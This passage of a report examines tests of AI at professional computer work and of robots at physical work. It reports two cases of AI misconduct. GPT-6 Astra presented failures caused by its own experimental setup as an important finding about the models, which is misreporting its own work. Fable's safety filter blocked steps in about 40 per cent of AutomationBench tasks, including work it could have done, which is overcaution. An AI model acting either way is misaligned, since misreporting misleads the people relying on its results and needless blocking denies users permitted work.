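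| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal tasks | 2 hours | An AI model checks a list of facts | 30%, February 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own work | – | The standard for Epoch AI's staff | 65% of requirements, October 2026 |

### METR's time horizons

METR gives the same tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to skilled people and to AI models. It measures the length of each task by how long it took the people who succeeded. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it is expected to succeed 50 or 80 per cent of the time.

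This measure compares a model with people's speed, not their success rate. METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, leaving out people who gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours fails half of two-hour tasks, but people might fail a fair number of them too.

The original set had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 took a person between one and four hours, yet that was the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR (2026) introduced a new version in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had tested. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. By March the best models were completing so much of the new set that the results depended increasingly on how METR analysed them. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake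 in the curve-fitting cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth.

### A reliability calculation

An employer usually needs work that succeeds more than half the time. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t without failing is then

P(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. If the model has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours, it completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. The ratio between its 80 and 50 per cent horizons is

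ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

so it can do tasks of about 39 minutes with 80 per cent success. For 99 per cent success, the tasks would have to take less than two minutes.

METR's results for two OpenAI models in 2025 show a larger drop. The forum user tdko listed each model's two horizons from the original version of the benchmark.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failures came at a constant rate | 80% horizon METR found | Ratio found |
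| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

The three-hour figure from May 2026 doesn't belong in this table, because METR had changed the tasks by then.

A larger drop means that the model fails at more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. This may be because it can't do some tasks, whatever their length. If a model can't do 10 per cent of tasks at all and fails at the rest at a constant hourly rate, the ratio falls from 0.32 to 0.20, close to the figures for o3 and GPT-5. The model may instead make many of its mistakes near the start of a task, for example by misreading the instructions. An employer could plan around tasks the model can't do more easily than around early mistakes.

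### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers far more occupations. It includes 44 from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, all occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

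Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top model in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60 per cent of comparisons, tied 14 per cent and lost 26 per cent.

Human level on this test is well below 100 per cent. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 14 per cent of the time, each would win 43 per cent of the time and score 57 per cent, because ties count towards the score. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74 per cent, so it was already outperforming the experts by this measure, and it is several generations older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

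But the measure counts how often AI loses without considering how badly. A consultant who usually writes slightly better reports than a colleague but ruins a client once a year is not the better consultant. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how OpenAI gets graders to judge work as a paying customer would, instead of rewarding a polished appearance. About 5 per cent of the tasks also assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

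Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI model judges the entries. It ranks AI models against one another and doesn't include the human work, so the ranking doesn't measure how the models compare with professionals.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the platform Upwork. The 240 projects cover 23 fields, took more than 6,000 hours and cost clients over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours on the platform.

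The work is real, but it doesn't represent remote jobs as a whole, because the organisers kept only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening. That favours design, animation, architecture and music. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over. Another wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone.

People judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's files at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in 2025, the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results as 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

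Better models account for only part of the rise. In the first round, an agent had one hour for each project and little of the software it needed. By July it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. Models could therefore probably have done better in 2025 than their low scores suggest, and the rise since then overstates how quickly they improved.

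Fable 5's score of 15.8 per cent is far below any plausible human level, although a second freelancer as good as the first would also score below 100 per cent, because some of their work would lose the comparison. Fable 5 isn't clearly cheaper than a person either. The organisers allowed it to spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each success would cost about $950, while clients had paid freelancers an average of $600. The actual cost per success is lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but that figure excludes the cost of finding the successes among the failures.

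Flaws in AI work are hard to find. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures, but a judge has to open the design file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, more than double the rates from human judges. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. This is a reason to trust AI-graded tests such as APEX-Agents for comparing models, but to be wary of using their scores to measure how much of the work is acceptable.

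The index also shows that time horizons don't apply to all computer work, since models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled person but too hard for AI, while a model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. "AI can do three-hour tasks" is a reasonable summary of METR's results for software, but it would be misleading for design work.

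### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI models could do some of his own work tasks. The models failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

A larger trial followed in October, when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

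Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the tasks' requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. Some requirements were much easier than others. Models could suggest promising research questions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

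A score like this can rise for a long time before it matters much to an employer. For example, a task might have ten requirements, with a model having the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The requirements of real work aren't independent, but the pattern may explain why a model could look useless as a replacement for a worker one year and adequate the next.

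*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round of tests, run in November on those two new models and four others. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's general capability index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both claims could be true if OpenAI means separate documents and spreadsheets, because Epoch AI also tests whether a model can decide what is worth producing.

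The test makes AI look worse in two ways. First, Epoch AI drops tasks that AI has mastered, such as a basic chart-drawing task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. This keeps the test informative, but the score no longer covers everything Epoch AI's staff do. Second, AI must meet every requirement in a single attempt. A new recruit might well fail to do that, because employees can normally ask questions and revise a draft. The test also has only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. The results are good evidence that the best models could not replace Epoch AI's researchers in late 2026, but weaker evidence about other kinds of work, such as payroll.

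### Office systems and specialised fields

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model receives the files it needs and hardly anything else. In APEX-Agents, made by the company Mercor, it has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. For example, it may have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law while ignoring folders on privacy law elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in February, at 30 per cent. The people who wrote the tasks used AI to help make them harder, so the tasks may not be typical of work in the three professions the benchmark covers.

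AutomationBench tests routine work in business software, such as updating customer records, and checks only whether the records end up right. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 31.4 per cent on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. That score relied on a second model, Claude Opus 5, because Fable's safety filter blocked steps in about 40 per cent of the tasks. An employer using Fable would also run into blocked steps, even on jobs the model had the skill to finish. Zapier sells automation software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

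*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, materials science and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing industries by their share of the economy. They prefer fields where the best models will be most valuable, because many other tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. This is a sensible way to follow the leading models, but a test that leaves out government and property because AI is worth less there can't show whether AI outperforms people at all cognitive work.

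### AI in charge of a shop

All these tests end within hours or days. Andon Labs, which studies how AI behaves when it works by itself, has run much longer trials. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company went from one vending machine to AI-run shops and cafés within a year.

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and gave an AI agent money, tools and the freedom to run it as it saw fit, according to co-founder Lukas Petersson's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the agent, Luna, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human assistants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna's choice of stock was odd. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*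 (2026) found two copies of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags.

Petersson's account of the launch came too early to confirm the $62,000 loss that Huxiu reported. Even if the figure is right, it is hard to interpret because new shops often lose money at first, and Andon Labs had no matching shop with a human manager. Its founders also weren't mainly trying to make a profit. Axel Backlund, the other founder, told ABC News that the aim was to understand how AI models behave in situations that the founders expect to become common (Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*).

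The mistakes are more informative than the loss. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display such purchases. A person in the kitchen would have avoided most of these errors without any special talent for business.

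### Why high scores and modest use can coexist

The café's missing stove is the kind of context that most tests supply. In the GDPval task about an insurance claim, the model receives both field reports. A real supervisor may first have to discover that the second report exists, persuade a busy colleague to send it, and know that the client sued over the last one. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index give the model one set of instructions and grade one set of results. None of them lets the model ask what the client really wants or requires it to fit its work around a company's plans or other people's.

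Someone also has to check the result. Let p be the chance that AI's work is usable, T the time a professional would need to do the whole job and c the time needed to check. If the professional starts again whenever the AI fails, the average human time is

c + (1 − p) × T

so trying AI first saves time only if c is less than p × T. The table uses the top scores on two of the tests as rough values of p.

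| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time without AI (T) | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Chance of success (p) | 74% | 15.8% |
| Longest check worth doing (p × T) | 5.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Average human time with a two-hour check | 3.8 hours | 26.4 hours |

With a two-hour check, AI saves nearly half of the professional's time on the first kind of task and less than a tenth on the second. These figures probably leave out some savings, because work that is slightly worse than an expert's may still be usable, and a professional can often repair a failure instead of starting again. They also don't account for mistakes that the check misses, which makes them too optimistic in that respect.

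Upwork has tried to measure the human contribution directly. It ran AI agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients, each with 5 to 20 acceptance criteria. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* argues that the effort needed to get the agents to finish, much of it from skilled people, is more useful to know than how many jobs they finished.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. The forecast applies to tasks like those in the tests, and it would be less reliable if models also learned to gather context and check their own work.

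### What the tests represent and what would settle the question

Nobody knows precisely what share of the economy's tasks these tests represent. GDPval covers 44 of the roughly 800 occupations in official US statistics, or about 5 per cent, though they include some large ones. Korinek and colleagues class occupations that employ 62 per cent of US workers as cognitive, but these include nurses and surgeons, much of whose work is physical. If self-contained computer tasks filled half the working time in those occupations, tests that covered all such tasks would represent about 31 per cent of all work. The half is only an assumption, and the existing tests fall well short of that coverage.

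These tests select for work that is easy to describe and grade, so adding another thousand tasks of the same kind would make the scores more precise but not more representative. Even a small sample could be informative if researchers drew it at random, as pollsters can learn about a whole country from a thousand people.

Some people already think the best models are close to AGI, if AGI is defined only by work done on computers. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, defines it as matching most experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on computers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this standard but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that simple errors are no longer the main problem. His definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer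 is only one part of them.

A convincing test of whether AI outperforms people across cognitive work would sample from everything that people in cognitive occupations do, in proportion to the hours they spend on it, including projects that last for months and depend on colleagues and clients. AI and human professionals would need the same access to information and the same chance to ask questions, and the comparison would have to include the effort of checking the work and the damage from mistakes. If AI did better on the tasks that take up most of those hours, it would outperform people at most cognitive work. To outperform them at all cognitive work, it would have to do better in every occupation, including on the tasks that people currently keep for themselves.

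Employers might first notice a simpler sign, that human review no longer improves AI's work enough to justify paying the reviewer. By October, only one task in Epoch AI's trial, drawing a basic chart, was close to this point, and Epoch AI had only partly automated it.

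## How machines compare with people at physical work

Almost all the tests of professional work take place on a computer, so AI could pass them all and still be unable to do a roofer's job. Whether AI outperforms people at all economically valuable work, or only at cognitive work, therefore depends on how well robots can do physical work.

In the division of US occupations that Korinek and colleagues use, 38 per cent of workers are outside management, professional, sales and office jobs, and most of them build, repair, cook, clean, drive or make things. That figure is a rough guide to how much work is physical. The physical share of working time could be higher or lower, since nurses do physical work but count as cognitive workers, and electricians spend part of the day reading plans and writing quotes.

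The AGI definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel excludes physical work, as do Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. ESPAI's two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), include it.

### Moravec's observation

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The contrast is even sharper now that AI can solve research-level problems in mathematics. Robots still struggle to fold clothes or move through a crowd, according to GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*.

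Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is very recent. Natural selection has refined the older skills so thoroughly that people use them without noticing, which makes the skills seem simple.

Another explanation is that people have written down a great deal of mathematics but hardly anything about how to hold a wet plate. Physical work also leaves less room for error, because a program can discard a bad proof and try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a plate. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to pick it up.

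Machines passed people in strength and precision long ago, so Moravec's observation doesn't apply to those abilities. Millions of industrial robots already work in factories. They do best in predictable surroundings, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) notes, while people have the advantage in unpredictable ones. A robot can weld car bodies all day because each one arrives in the same position, whereas a plumber finds a different arrangement of pipes under every sink.

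### How a robot learns

Engineers call the program that controls a robot a policy. It takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. Developers now commonly build one as follows:

1. They start with a model that already knows something about the world. It may be a language model that can also interpret images, in which case the result is called a vision-language-action model. Or it may be a video generator, which has learned how scenes usually change.
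2. People demonstrate tasks, often by steering the robot's arms by remote control, while a computer records the images and the arms' movements.
3. Developers train the model to predict, from the images and the instruction, which movements the person made next.
4. They may add practice in simulation, where a robot can drop a thousand cups at no cost and the developers can vary the lighting and clutter.
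5. They usually train the policy further on one type of robot, and often on the particular tasks it will do.
6. In use, the policy looks at the scene, makes a short movement, looks again and repeats.

Small errors can compound when a robot has been trained to imitate people. If its hand, reaching for a cup, drifts a centimetre from where a demonstrator's would have been, the scene differs slightly from its training data. Its next movement is then likely to be a little worse, and the hand can drift further until it misses the cup.

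The choice of starting model seems to make little difference. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared two similar robot-control policies, one built from a language model and the other from a video generator, on 50 simulated tasks. The first succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time and the second 91.4 per cent.

### Why training data are scarce

Developers can't easily collect robot data on the scale of the text they use to train large language models. They could copy text that people had already put on the internet for other reasons, but someone has to record robot demonstrations on purpose, in real time. Developers train a large language model on more than a trillion words. Reading a trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 67 million hours, and a thousand people each demonstrating tasks for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to record that many hours.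 The comparison is rough, because an hour of demonstration isn't equivalent to an hour of reading.

Online videos of people working are only partly useful for training robots, because they don't record how hard a hand presses, and a robot's gripper moves differently from a hand. Simulations supply forces and joint positions but are less reliable for soft or slippery materials.

Researchers disagree about whether more data would be enough. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics calls that premise fundamentally flawed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Yann LeCun also argues that methods that worked for language don't work for robots. There is some evidence that developers could make better use of the data they have. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), an extra stage of training raised a robot policy's score on multi-step tasks with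 unfamiliar objects from 47.5 to 82.5 per cent, with partial credit for completed steps.

### Success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In 2026 tests, robots' success rates ranged from almost zero to over 90 per cent. Several of the tests included π0.5, a policy from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. The table includes results from *WLA³* (2026), which used a real robot, and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which tests whether policies have common sense about objects.

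| Test | Preparation | Success rate of π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 simulated tasks in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* | A standard set of tasks, with new wording and, in half the trials, changed surroundings | 80% |
| Six real tasks in *WLA³* | Demonstrations of the same tasks, followed by changes in position, lighting or background | 66% |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | No training on the tasks | Below 30% on every task |

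The tasks differ in difficulty, so preparation may not explain the whole drop. But the other policies in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* also had success rates below 30 per cent on every task. In its tests of physical reasoning, success fell below 20 per cent when something hid or covered the object, and to zero when the object was inside a container. Policies with very different designs failed in the same ways, and the researchers suspect that the cause is their shared training data, a set of demonstrations in which such situations are rare.

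Newer policies do better after task-specific training. The policy in *WLA³* succeeded 82 per cent of the time on the same six tasks. The policy in *Beyond Data Scaling* succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on short, familiar tasks for one arm, but 72 per cent on tasks that needed two. But it attempted each task only ten times, and a robot that succeeds in nine of ten attempts could have a true success rate between about 56 and almost 100 per cent.

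Many robot failures come at the end of a task. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test, a robot-control policy called DreamZero completed under 5 per cent of tabletop tasks but scored 34 for progress. Policies often chose a sensible sequence of actions and finished the early steps, then failed at the last steps, which needed the most precision.

The leading general-purpose models have a similar problem when they control robots. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 attempts at handling objects (42 per cent) and Fable in 45. In another test, which required the model to find a seat and sit down, Gemini 4 Argon found the seat in seven of eight attempts. In seven it got within 20 centimetres and tried to sit, but it never succeeded. A one-year-old could probably sit down, but might not understand the instruction.

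There are early signs that robots can combine skills in new ways. *Media Monitor* reports that Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 model came close to putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, although its training had not covered that task. The result is promising for research, but an employer would need the robot to succeed almost every time.

### Speed, reliability and price

*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a humanoid robot that the sewing-technology company Aitu is developing for clothing factories. At an exhibition in May, the robot took ten seconds to move a piece of fabric onto a table. Aitu's chief executive said it could do only simple loading and unloading, at 20 to 30 per cent of a person's efficiency, and needed different hands for different steps. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026)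 reports that people were also faster than humanoids in car factories as of August.

A slow robot can still be useful because it can work around the clock. If Aitu's robot ran for all 168 hours of the week, it would do as much as a person does in 34 to 50 hours, about one full-time job. But it would have to run with very little help. If each movement took ten seconds and one in a hundred failed, somebody would have to step in about every 17 minutes. To fail only once per eight-hour shift, the robot would need to succeed 99.97 per cent of the time, far above the rates in any of these tests.

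Price is a smaller obstacle. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500 and that 1X rents out a household model for $499 a month, or about $6,000 a year. Both cost much less than a year of full-time wages in a rich country. Western companies' pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 each to build.

Production figures are a poor guide to how many robots do useful work. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, estimates that manufacturers made over 20,000 humanoids in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024, but that real-world use grew by only 10 per cent. Most were used for purposes such as research and data collection. Larger orders are now coming. The carmaker BYD plans to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids in its factories in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000. Experts doubt that humanoids will improve the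 efficiency of car factories as much as their supporters claim, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026).

Machines built for a narrower purpose are further ahead. Amazon says its Blue Jay robot can pick and store 75 per cent of the types of item in its warehouses (The Robot Report, 2026). A warehouse with such robots might need far fewer people but would still need someone to handle the other types.

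### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have a longer track record than humanoid robots. In 2005 five vehicles drove themselves across more than 130 miles of desert in a race organised by the US military's research agency. Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 15 years after the race. It later expanded to other cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles.

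AGI Society cites Waymo's comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers as a benchmark for autonomous driving. The study, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo researchers carried it out, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The distance was also too short to compare deaths, because US drivers average about one death per 80 million miles.

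The result is good evidence that a machine can outperform people at a difficult physical task. But it applies only to the places and conditions where Waymo operates, while a human driver can take a job in a new town without a company mapping the streets first. A taxi driver may also lift suitcases or help a frail passenger to the door. Driving is in some ways easier than housework, since roads have lanes and rules and a car is supposed to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch almost everything it works on.

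The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a LEAP question about what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide. The question is meant to measure how much of the work machines have taken over, which crash rates don't show.

### Whether capable AI would soon solve robotics

People who expect rapid progress argue that robots mainly lack intelligence, which AI companies are getting better at producing. Automated researchers might design policies that learn from far fewer demonstrations, or simulations accurate enough to replace most demonstrations. Each working robot would also collect data for the next model, and a company could send an improved policy to all its robots overnight. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes a professional forecaster who expects real effects on such jobs in the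 near term and calls them nearly inevitable.

One counterargument is that much of the progress in robotics has to happen in the physical world. Better software can sometimes make up for simple hardware, but it can't give a gripper a sense of touch. A robot that works near people also has to be safe when it falls or grips something incorrectly. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, says that AI makes robots much more complex to test and validate because the robots act more independently. Self-driving cars took more than a decade to develop, even with some of the best-funded engineers in the world.

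Forecasts for humanoid robots differ. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in January that they would reach human-level ability in 2026, but the year's test results contradict this. LeCun said the same month that no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Caixin Global (2026) reports expert estimates that humanoids will reach a mass market in two to ten years. International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, thinks truly versatile ones could be five to ten years away if development is slow. His caution carries some weight because he sells humanoids.

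On average, economists gave a 14 per cent chance to Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario for 2030, in which robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The scenario also requires AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, so the economists may have thought such robots alone were more likely.

Even after a breakthrough, companies would have to build the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long that would take. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs about six, so current supply would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if they used every gearbox of that type. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two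 years or more in the West.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If factories made 10 million in 2030 and doubled output every year after that, the total would pass a billion in 2036. For comparison, billions of people do physical work. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the expansion, and robots that helped build factories and other robots could speed it up. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects a much slower change, because earlier technologies took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

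The supply of gearboxes and factories limits how many robots can be deployed, not what a robot can do. If one affordable robot could do any manual job better than a person, the claim that machines can outperform people would be true of physical work long before there were enough robots to replace most workers. Robots' difficulty with unfamiliar objects and precise final movements is stronger evidence against that claim today, because building more of the same robots would not solve it.
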